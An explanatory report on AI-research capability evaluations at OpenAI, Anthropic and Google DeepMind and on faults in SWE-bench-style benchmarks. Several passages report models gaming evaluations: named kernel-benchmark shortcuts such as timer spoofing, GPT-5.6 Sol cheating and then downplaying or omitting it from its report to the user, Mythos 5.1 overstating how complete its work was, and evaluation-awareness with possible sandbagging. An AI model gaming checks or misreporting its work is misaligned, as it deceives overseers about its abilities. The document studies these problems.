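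OPQA, short for "OpenAI-Proof Q and A", consists of 20 past problems at OpenAI, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day. The model gets the code and the records of the affected runs and has to find the cause. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting OPQA results for GPT-5.2 alongside results from the pull request test, MLE-bench and PaperBench.

The scores were very low. In March 2026, in the card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2-Codex 8.33%. A month later, in the card for GPT-5.5, it gave the newer GPT-5.3-Codex 5.8%. The set has 20 problems, so the models solved between one and two on average each time they went through it. If OpenAI gave GPT-5.2-Codex three attempts at each problem, 8.33% would be five successes out of 60, and gaining or losing one success by chance would have changed the score by almost two points. The newer model's lower score therefore doesn't show that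 it was worse at this work.

Low scores are unsurprising because OpenAI chose problems that had each held up a major project for a day. The delays would have been shorter if anyone at the company could have found the cause in an hour.

This choice makes OPQA better suited to OpenAI's Critical threshold, fully automated research, than to High. A model that could run AI research by itself would have to deal with problems like these. High requires a model to be as useful as a mid-career engineer, who could fail most of the 20 problems when working alone and still be a great help, because most problems in a research project are easier. A high score on OPQA would have been strong evidence that a model had reached High, but a low score was much weaker evidence that it had not.

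### Problems the models had no way to solve

OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it dropped OPQA because a review found that some of the problems were not solvable under test conditions, which made the results "harder to interpret".

A problem that OpenAI's staff solved can be impossible for a model to solve in a test if the model lacks resources they had. In the invented example, the researchers could repeat the run without interruptions and see whether the result improved, or ask the colleague who wrote the script. A model with only a copy of the old files can do neither. If someone has since changed the script and the records don't show which data it originally read, the model can list possible causes but cannot tell which is right.

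OpenAI did not say how many of the 20 problems had this fault. The next table shows how well the two models would have done on the remaining problems if 5, 10 or 15 were faulty.

| Impossible problems | Highest possible score | GPT-5.2-Codex on the rest | GPT-5.3-Codex on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8% | 6% |
| 5 | 75% | 11% | 8% |
| 10 | 50% | 17% | 12% |
| 15 | 25% | 33% | 23% |

Even if half of the problems were impossible, GPT-5.2-Codex would have failed five out of six attempts at the others. It would have solved more than half of the solvable ones only if at least 17 of the 20 were impossible, which is more than "some" suggests. So one conclusion holds despite the fault, which is that these models could rarely diagnose the kind of problem that had stopped a major project.

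The impossible problems distort the comparison with an engineer more, because an engineer who had only the same files would have failed them too. To make that comparison, OpenAI would need to know how people scored under the same conditions.

OPQA was also meant to add to the evidence from the pull request evaluation. Agreement between two evaluations is more reassuring if their errors are likely to differ. But impossible problems and hidden tests that reject correct work both lower a model's score. If both evaluations had such faults, both made the models look further from the threshold than they were, and comparing the results could not have revealed the error.

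OpenAI was probably still right to rule out a High rating in the spring of 2026. In July, it tested the stronger GPT-5.6 models on the revised suite and again found them below High, and in September it reached the same conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. If those findings are sound, the weaker spring models were also below High. The low OPQA scores had made the case against a High rating look stronger than it was.

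### Forty-one bugs in research experiments

The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation uses 41 real bugs from experiments at OpenAI. Each took experienced researchers several hours to several days to fix. The set is about twice as large as OPQA, and its easiest bugs are much easier than OPQA's problems.

OpenAI expects progress in debugging to come early. Many of the tasks require searching through a lot of information, such as code, settings and the output of past runs, but no new infrastructure. A language model can read this information much faster than a person can, so OpenAI called debugging a possible "early bellwether" for research ability in general. By the same reasoning, a model could become very good at finding bugs well before it was good at the rest of research, so a high score on these tasks would not settle whether it had reached High.

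The evaluation also includes six tasks in alignment auditing, which means checking whether a model has learned behavior its developers did not intend. In real experiments, OpenAI's researchers had found both misbehaving models and faulty training environments. A training environment is a simulated task that rewards a model for doing well, and a faulty one might, for example, give full marks to a model that deletes the tests that check its work. The model being evaluated has to rediscover such a problem without a hint about what to look for.

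These six tasks come closest to a researcher's real situation. Someone with a failed run knows there is a problem, but a model that has learned to cheat may produce excellent results and give nobody a reason to look for one. The other 41 tasks cover only bugs that someone at OpenAI eventually noticed. The set cannot include bugs that spoiled a result without anyone realising, and these may do the most damage because researchers go on to build on the false result.

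Scores on the debugging tasks rose quickly. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a median score of 50.5%. In July, OpenAI reported that two of the GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, had improved "meaningfully" on GPT-5.5, and charted their scores. GPT-6 Astra reached 78.05% in September.

Astra's score matches solving 32 of 41 bugs with no partial credit, so the six auditing tasks do not seem to count towards it unless they are among the 41. GPT-5.5's score falls between the results for 20 bugs (48.8%) and 21 bugs (51.2%). It probably summarises several attempts, so the two figures may not be exactly comparable. However, a difference in averaging cannot explain a gain of more than 27 points in under five months.

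The scores also allow a rough estimate of the models' time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time. If GPT-5.5 mostly solved the quicker bugs and failed the slower ones, its horizon for debugging was close to the median time a researcher had spent on a bug in the set, somewhere between hours and days. Astra's horizon would be longer.

This estimate could be too generous. A researcher's two days on a bug may include a night waiting for a run to finish and an afternoon of meetings, and a model that reads the finished records skips the wait. METR times people on tasks they do from start to finish, so its figures and this estimate measure different things.

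### How close Astra came to the threshold

In September, OpenAI said that 78.05% was still below its indicative threshold for High. If the score counts whole bugs, the threshold is at least 33 out of 41, or about 80%, and Astra could have been anywhere from one to nine bugs short of it.

With 41 tasks, a gap of one or two bugs means little. If OpenAI had drawn its bugs at random from a much larger collection of similar ones, a model that solved 32 of the 41 might, by the usual 95% margin of error, be able to solve anywhere from 63% to 88% of the whole collection. If the threshold was 80% or 85%, a different selection of equally hard bugs could easily have changed whether Astra met it.

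It is also unclear what score a mid-career engineer would get. OpenAI's researchers fixed all 41 bugs between them, but probably no single person could have fixed them all, and each bug likely went to someone who knew that part of the code. A mid-career engineer who was new to most of these experiments might well score below 78%. If so, OpenAI set its threshold higher than its definition of High requires.

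There are still reasons to set the threshold high. An assistant's value to a researcher depends on much more than finding bugs. If models improve at debugging first, a model that only matches an engineer at debugging is probably worse than that engineer at planning an experiment or deciding whether to believe its result. A high threshold for debugging partly makes up for this.

OpenAI's comments on the results are less helpful. In July, it wrote that the models "still solve only a subset of difficult debugging tasks", and it used the same sentence about Astra in September, although Astra had solved more than three-quarters of the bugs.

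### Fast code for OpenAI's own hardware

KernelGen 1P is the other part of the suite that draws on OpenAI's private work. A kernel is a small program that performs one basic operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on the chips that train and run AI models. "1P" stands for "first-party", because the kernels are for OpenAI's own hardware.

A training run repeats the same few operations a huge number of times, so a faster kernel saves a lot of computing. If one kernel takes up a tenth of a 60-day training run, making it twice as fast shortens the run by three days. Few engineers are good at writing fast kernels, because the fastest way to arrange a calculation depends on details such as how much data a chip can hold close to its processing units.

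The model starts with reference material, the software for writing and running kernels, and tests of correctness and speed. It has to write a kernel that gives the right answers, then make it faster than a baseline version. The model can keep looking for a faster version and may find one that no engineer at OpenAI had thought of, whereas in the pull request test it has to arrive at a result that an engineer has already reached. The hardware is also unfamiliar, so the model can't rely on examples for common chips from its training data.

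A score based on speed also rewards cheating, especially when the model can run the speed test itself. OpenAI names three shortcuts that do not count:

- **Host-side compute:** the program does the calculation on the computer's ordinary processor instead of the chip under test.
- **Benchmark spoofing:** the program interferes with the measurement, for example by making the timer stop early.
- **Overfitting to the grading harness:** the kernel is fast or correct only for the particular cases that the test uses. If every test multiplied tables with 1,024 rows, a kernel that failed on all other sizes would pass.

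The models of 2026 look for such shortcuts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, Sol sometimes took more elaborate steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. In its private reasoning, it often described its strategy as cheating, but it then played the strategy down or left it out of its report to the user. METR also caught Sol cheating unusually often.

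KernelGen's guards therefore have to work against a model that anticipates them. If they fail, a shortcut that gets past the graders makes the model look more capable than it is, which is the opposite of the error in OPQA. For a safety rating, overstating capability is less dangerous than understating it, but it would matter more to an OpenAI manager deciding whether to let the model write kernels unsupervised.

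OpenAI gives the KernelGen scores only in charts. It wrote in July that Sol "performs strongly on kernel optimization" and in September used the same sentence for Astra, changing only the model's name. That sentence doesn't state how much faster the kernels were than the baseline, or how they compared with the work of OpenAI's own specialists.

### The revised suite and the High rating

The other three tests use public tasks. In NanoGPT, the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. In PostTrainBench Lite, it has five hours to improve an existing open-source model. In MLE-Bench Revised, it enters 72 machine-learning competitions, some from 2025 and 2026.

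GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's suite of research tasks, according to the technology news site The Decoder. That is a large gain for one generation of models, but the combined score is hard to translate into an engineer's abilities because a point means something different in each test. In the debugging evaluation, 100% means that the model found every bug. In NanoGPT, a perfect score would require training a model in no time, and the best human solution, which trains about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline, scores 72.38%. In PostTrainBench Lite, a model gets full marks for matching the version of the open-source model that its makers trained to follow instructions.

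The results on the longer tasks support the view that the models are better at debugging than at other research skills. In July, OpenAI found that its models often fell back on a few familiar strategies when they had to improve another model. Given more time to reason, they sometimes focused too narrowly on the target test, which lowered their scores and which OpenAI called "a poor research decision."

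OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High eleven weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess High capability in self-improvement from "additional informational assessments". For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had listed all five tests together and mentioned an indicative threshold only for debugging, so readers could not tell how much weight it gave the other four.

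Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews OpenAI's system cards in detail, praised the company for "admitting this rather than dodging". OpenAI's policy requires tighter security for a High rating in this area, and the company also added closer monitoring and more checks on the model's alignment. Mowshowitz doubted that these steps would be enough if the danger were serious.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. This does little to weaken the High rating, since deliberately underperforming would have lowered the model's scores. It matters more for the Critical threshold, which OpenAI still has to rule out.

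## What Anthropic and Google DeepMind report about their internal tests

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also test how close their models are to doing an AI researcher's job, but the main tests they have used don't involve reproducing pull requests by the company's own staff, as OpenAI's test does. Anthropic started with research tasks written for the purpose. It later built CoBench, in which a model has to explain what caused real problems at the company. Google DeepMind has used a public set of research tasks.

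### Where each company draws the line

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives two ways the company's threshold can be met. A model meets the threshold if it could replace every research scientist and research engineer at Anthropic at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is the likely reason. In practice, it looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

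Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose severe risks. Version 3.0, from September 2025, includes two for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

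OpenAI's High threshold is much lower than full replacement of researchers. A model that writes and debugs code as well as a good mid-career engineer but often chooses poor experiments could not replace Anthropic's senior researchers, but OpenAI might rate it High because it would be a valuable assistant to every OpenAI researcher. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, and Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below Anthropic's own threshold. These decisions are compatible and do not show which model is better at research.

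OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up in research, while Anthropic looks for a doubling. A company whose research sped up steadily would probably reach Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's research tasks of 2025

In its system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic included six tasks under the name "Internal AI research evaluation suite 1". It used the same six in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* that September, and again in the card that Anthropic published with Opus 4.5 in November:

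- **Kernels:** make a low-level program for AI chips run faster.
- **Time series forecasting:** build a model that predicts later values in a series from earlier ones.
- **Text-based reinforcement learning:** use rewards to train a model on a task in text.
- **LLM training:** speed up the code that trains a small language model.
- **Quadruped reinforcement learning:** use rewards to train the controller of a simulated four-legged robot.
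- **Novel compiler:** write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions that a machine can run, for an unfamiliar language.

These tasks resemble pieces of a research engineer's work, but they do not come from changes that Anthropic's staff merged. In its 2025 evaluations, Anthropic also used the hardest problems from SWE-bench Verified, which are based on real code changes in open-source projects. Anthropic also had a second internal suite, which it reported as a single item and not task by task.

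To interpret the scores in the first suite, Anthropic estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach them. For example, if an engineer would need eight hours to make a training program three times as fast, a model that achieves the same speed-up has done eight hours' worth of work on that task, even if it finishes in 20 minutes.

This kind of scoring has some advantages over the pull request test. A model that doubles the program's speed gets partial credit, whereas a pull request attempt scores zero unless it passes every hidden test. The result also includes a human comparison, which OpenAI's pull request scores lacked.

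Once models do better than the people they are compared with, the test is saturated as a measure of human-level ability, even if scores keep rising. If a model makes the program 50 times as fast, its score still helps to rank it against other models, but nobody knows how long an engineer would need to match that speedup, or whether one could. Like the pull request test, the suite also leaves out the work of choosing a goal.

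### Why Anthropic stopped relying on the suite

By September 2026, recent models had exceeded the highest human baselines on many of the automated tasks that Anthropic had described in its card for Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not run these tasks for Mythos 5.1 because the results no longer had much influence on its decisions about the threshold.

A test that models pass cannot rule out a dangerous ability, so Anthropic needed other evidence. Its February 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR agreed with the rating but called the evidence inadequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It agreed partly because of its own tests, and partly because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated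 research in an important field.

The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about a model that many people have used, but it can't help a company decide before release whether its safeguards are strong enough.

Anthropic also changed its safety policy in February. Version 3.0 puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic still has a threshold for automated research, but the change gives more weight to judgements that depend on more than a single score.

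In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. It was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests had saturated and it saw early signs that its research might be speeding up.

### CoBench and the causes of real problems

Anthropic built CoBench from issues that its own engineers had solved. For each one, the model gets the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood at a past moment, and has to work out the root cause. Another model grades the answer, using a rubric to compare it with the cause Anthropic eventually identified.

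In CoBench, the model explains what went wrong. Like OpenAI's debugging tasks, CoBench therefore tests diagnosis, which a pull request task leaves out.

The hypothetical data bug described earlier, in which a training script went back to the first data file after every interruption, would suit this format. The snapshot might contain the script, the records of the run and a message from someone who restarted it overnight. A good answer would trace the repeated data to the restarts. An answer that identified the repetition but not its cause might get some credit, and one that attributed the problem to the new mixture of data might get none.

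The internal messages make these problems more realistic than those in OPQA, OpenAI's set of 20 major delays, where the model got code and run records. An engineer investigating a failed run would normally read what colleagues had written about it. However, the messages make the timing of the snapshot important. A snapshot from the morning of the failure might lack the evidence that later settled the question, while one from the next afternoon might include a colleague's correct guess.

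Hidden tests can reject correct code because it uses an unexpected name. Grading by rubric avoids this problem, but the grading model may misjudge whether two explanations describe the same cause. The rubric also has to specify how much credit a model gets if it lists five possible causes and one is right. And the official cause may be incomplete if the engineers stopped looking once they had a fix that worked.

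### How far the models are from 85%

Anthropic thinks a model able to replace all its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, and possibly much higher. As with OpenAI's tests, a high score alone would not show that a model could replace them.

A high mark makes sense because Anthropic's engineers collectively solved all of these issues, so a model that could replace the whole staff should solve nearly all of those that are solvable from the snapshots. The remaining 15 points allow for grading mistakes and for issues that nobody could solve from the snapshot alone.

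That allowance may be too small if CoBench has the same fault as OPQA. If 25% of the problems were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 75%, which is below the threshold.

Anthropic published the September scores in a chart. Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, includes some figures from the August risk report, but describes the test only as measuring how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and "Model 2", a more capable internal model, scored 62.8%. The test is very probably CoBench, because Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 did somewhat worse on CoBench than Mythos Preview.

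Model 2 was about 22 points short of the mark. If 15% of the problems were impossible, it solved about 74% of the others (62.8 out of 85). That is well below what replacing the whole staff would require, but an assistant that could explain three-quarters of such problems would save researchers a lot of time. A model at that level might be close to OpenAI's High threshold.

CoBench is less useful for ranking models of similar ability. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. One possible reason is that Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations, even though both models had the same token budget. A scaffold that made Mythos 5.1 investigate for longer might have raised its score, but Anthropic doubts the difference would have been large and still counts the result as evidence that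 the model could not replace its staff.

### A combined index of many benchmarks

Anthropic also tracks its models' general progress with a single number, the Anthropic ECI, which is its version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. The method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. The score of Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, is fixed at 130.

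| Model | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

Anthropic calculated the ranges by repeating the calculation 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The ranges overlap so much that a different choice of benchmarks could easily change the order of the three models.

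Anthropic uses the index mainly to check whether AI progress is accelerating. If AI were dramatically speeding up research, the scores of new models should rise more steeply over time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend, and later models have exceeded that trend by a similar margin. Anthropic concludes that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate.

The data fit that account but are too limited to rule out a moderate change of pace. Less than five months passed between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1, and each model's range is about ten points wide.

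A general index can also miss progress in research work. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the index, or about a month of progress. It was 12.5 points ahead on what appears to be CoBench. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 many general skills because it was meant for internal work. If so, the index understates the ability that matters most for the threshold, and a test based on the company's own problems measures it better.

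### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

The rating of Mythos 5.1 depended most on the experience of Anthropic's staff, and less on CoBench and the index. Staff had used the model extensively before its release and did not find it close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers. Among other faults, it often stated guesses as facts and exaggerated how much of its work was complete. A test that compares only the final explanation with a known cause could miss both of these faults.

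METR tested the newer Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. METR based this judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and on the model's strong performance in Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model faster. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely.

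There is little disagreement about full replacement, so the dispute concerns Anthropic's other condition, a dramatic acceleration of research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, citing a new METR estimate that AI was making the company's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had considered this possibility too. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that, in a private version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration just below a factor of two and called it plausible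 that the true figure was higher.

CoBench cannot settle whether a model has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. A score well below 85% is good evidence that the model cannot replace the researchers, but it does not rule out a large speedup. If coding and debugging had taken up half of the researchers' time and the model now did both almost instantly, research could go nearly twice as fast while they still made every important decision.

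### Google DeepMind's use of public tasks

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine-learning research as one of four risk areas, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. To test its models' research ability, the company has used RE-Bench, a public set of seven research-engineering tasks written by METR. In one, the model has to speed up a language-model fine-tuning program without changing its result.

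Each RE-Bench task comes with a simple starting solution, which scores 0, and a strong reference solution, which scores 1. METR also collected 71 attempts by 61 human experts, who had eight hours per attempt. A model's score can therefore be clearly compared with human scores, as in Anthropic's 2025 suite, with the same limitation once models outperform the experts.

None of the tasks come from Google's own pull requests. A good score shows that a model can solve compact research problems, but not that it can navigate Google's code or work out why a Google training run failed. The tasks are also public, which makes contamination a greater risk than with private code.

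In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro was below the company's critical levels for machine-learning research. That result is weak evidence about the Gemini models of late 2026. Anthropic's human baselines were at first useful for comparison with its models, but within about a year the models had passed many of them. RE-Bench has a human baseline of similar length.

Google DeepMind has since revised its policy to version 3.1, which its *Frontier safety* page dates to April 2026. The article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new version adds tracked capability levels, which lead to assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. An earlier trigger is useful if models' research ability is rising quickly, since the company may need months to prepare its defences.

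Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also puts machine-learning research in the same part of the policy as misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It covers misuse by people in a separate part. The grouping is sensible because a model that does a company's research needs access to its code and computers, and could use that access to cause harm without help from a malicious person.

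### The three companies side by side

The table includes two tests each for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies changed their approach in 2026.

| Test | Source of tasks | Number of tasks | Grading | Human comparison | What is public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Monorepo-Bench | Changes in a large internal repository | Not stated | Every hidden test must pass | No human score | Method and charts | Dropped in July 2026 |
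| OpenAI: research debugging | Bugs in its own experiments | 41 | Share of bugs solved | Fixes took researchers hours to days | Method and some exact scores | In use in September 2026 |
| Anthropic: research suite 1 | Written for testing | 6 | A separate score for each task | Estimated hours of skilled work | Task names and descriptions | Not run for Mythos 5.1 |
| Anthropic: CoBench | Past issues at the company | Slightly more in September 2026 than in August | A model applies a rubric | Engineers solved all the issues | Method and charts | In use in September 2026 |
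| Google DeepMind: RE-Bench | Written by METR | 7 | Score relative to a reference solution | 71 expert attempts of eight hours | The tasks themselves | Used in 2025 |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable. GPT-6 Astra solved 78% of OpenAI's debugging tasks and Model 2 apparently scored 63% on CoBench, but Astra is not necessarily the better debugger, because OpenAI's bugs may have been easier or its records more complete. Even Anthropic's August and September charts are not directly comparable, because the company added problems in between, although it thinks they made little difference to the scores.

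The companies' thresholds are not comparable either, so similar scores on the two tests would support very different conclusions. Anthropic would expect a model that could replace its entire research staff to score at least 85%. OpenAI's indicative threshold for debugging was higher than Astra's 78%, and reaching it would suggest that a model might be as useful as one mid-career engineer.

OpenAI and Anthropic both found that older tests no longer gave them enough information about their best models, and both began testing whether models could diagnose faults from the company's own work. On each company's set, the best model with a known score solved well over half of the problems. The two companies used separate private material, so a few unusually easy bugs are unlikely to explain both results. However, both sets favour problems whose cause somebody could find and write down, and models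 may do worse on other problems.

RE-Bench is the only test in the table that any company could run on any model without seeing another company's code, so it is more useful than CoBench or Monorepo-Bench for comparing developers. A test built from Google's own problems would be a better guide than RE-Bench to whether Gemini could take over research at Google.

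## What published tests of the same design reveal

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether Monorepo-Bench's hidden tests are fair. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro have the same basic design, but anyone can download their public tasks. OpenAI audited both in 2026 and found so many faulty tasks that it stopped recommending either benchmark. Other researchers asked maintainers whether they would accept AI-written changes that had passed the tests. A few companies have also built similar benchmarks from private code.

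### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs an issue, which is a public bug report or feature request, with the pull request that resolved it, and uses the issue as the prompt. Some of the projects' tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. The 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified.

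Most of these 500 problems are small. The reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, according to Epoch AI.

By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of them:

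- **Overly strict tests (35.5%):** the tests demand details of one particular solution and reject others that work.
- **Missing requirements (18.8%):** the tests check for features that the description never mentions.
- **Other faults (5.1%):** a mixture of problems that fit neither group.

One of the strict tests comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. The task is to make a diagram tool display type information. The engineer happened to name a function "get_annotation", and the tests import it by that name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check any of its work.

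OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500, and there may be more among the unaudited ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect model would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

### Solutions the models remembered

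Some models passed tests that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1, which it had evidently learned from the project's release notes.

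Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. Some of the successes may have been good guesses, but a gain that looked like better programming could have come from remembering a few details.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had the real solution and up to 15 turns to test each model for prior exposure to the problem, and another model rated how much the responses revealed. OpenAI then checked the strongest cases for hints GPT-5 might have leaked. All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's description and solution from only its ID.

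Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. When a test requires an arbitrary name, a model is unlikely to pass unless it remembers the solution. As models solve more of the fair problems, the differences between their scores depend increasingly on the unfair ones, and therefore on what the models remember. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for this reason, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

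### Why a pull request makes a poor exam

The engineers wrote these tests for a working project, where it is sound for a test to import "get_annotation" because the function exists and the test protects it from later changes. If a colleague renames the function, the test fails, and she reads the error message and updates the name. A model in an evaluation is never shown that message, so it can fail just for choosing a different name.

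Task descriptions can also leave out information that the original reviewers had. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, merged a pull request that fixed three bugs in the same function, and its reviewers could see all three in the linked issues. The benchmark's description covers only one, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* traces such faults to the way people work together. Contributors and maintainers often settle what a change should do in a long discussion, so the original description, the merged code and the tests don't always match. They have no need to fix the mismatches, because they already know what they agreed. Someone who turns the pull request into an evaluation task has to fix them, often without being able to ask the people involved.

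### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe 1,865 problems that their company, Scale AI, collected from 41 codebases to test AI models. The real solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across four files. Contractors and engineers rewrote the problem descriptions, checked that the tests were relevant and removed tests that gave inconsistent results. They also added a list of requirements to each problem, along with any names the code had to use to pass the tests.

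Scale published 731 of the tasks. OpenAI later audited them, first using an automated filter that flagged 286 as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), while the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

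Overly strict tests and missing requirements appeared again, along with misleading descriptions. OpenAI also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the whole set, while the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score on the public set had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests can explain at most 69 of those passes. In the others, the model passed despite a strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading description, by remembering the solution, guessing what the tests checked or inferring it from nearby code. A model can therefore score above 70% on a set where 30% of the tasks are broken, but such a score is hard to interpret.

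The score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in only eight months, while gains on OpenAI's own pull request test were slow over about the same period. But GPT-5 scored the 23.3% under a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task. *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale Labs' public leaderboard, lists GPT-5 at a higher reasoning setting with 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% in later runs, which apparently allowed up to 250 steps and had no cost limit. A larger budget alone could account for about 16 of the 57 points gained.

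Scale has since released a second version of the benchmark. In October 2026, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* listed Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on the full set and 98% on a harder subset. If Scale repaired or removed the broken tasks, these scores suggest the best models can now make nearly any change of this kind once someone has described it fairly. Contamination may also have raised the scores, since the original public tasks had been online for a year.

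Scale lists the scores without explaining how the tasks changed. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail. This would record audit results, unstated requirements and checks for leaked solutions, and include a separate score on any cleaner subset. With audit trails for both versions, readers could tell how much of the rise to 99.4% came from better models and how much from better tasks.

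### How much the prompt gives away

The requirements in SWE-bench Pro make its tests fairer, but they also give the model part of the solution. One problem comes from Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every published book. The model must write code that looks up a book's details on Google Books when Amazon has none. The requirements name the file to edit and the function to write. They also specify that the program should log a warning and skip the book if Google returns two matches for it.

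Deng and colleagues measured the effect by removing the requirements and names. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when the model has more freedom. That is probably part of the explanation, but the experiment does not separate it from another effect: without the requirements, the model also has to decide for itself how to handle cases such as two matches, and it may decide badly.

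About two-thirds of GPT-5's successes depended on details that someone had added after seeing the finished solution. If the prompts for OpenAI's pull request test were as detailed as those in SWE-bench Pro, its scores measure how well a model follows a specification. Short prompts would make the scores a better measure of engineering judgement, but the tests would reject more good work.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* avoids this choice. Snorkel, which makes data for training and testing AI, points out that the Open Library prompt is 6,008 characters long and mentions about 39 names from the code. Its own benchmark uses short instructions that read like messages from a colleague. An AI agent then reads each submitted solution and adapts the tests to it, following a procedure that experts wrote. A function with an unexpected name can therefore pass, but the grader, as in CoBench, is a model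 that can make mistakes.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Strict tests make models look worse than they are, but tests also miss much of what a reviewer cares about, which makes models look better than they are. METR has studied the second error twice.

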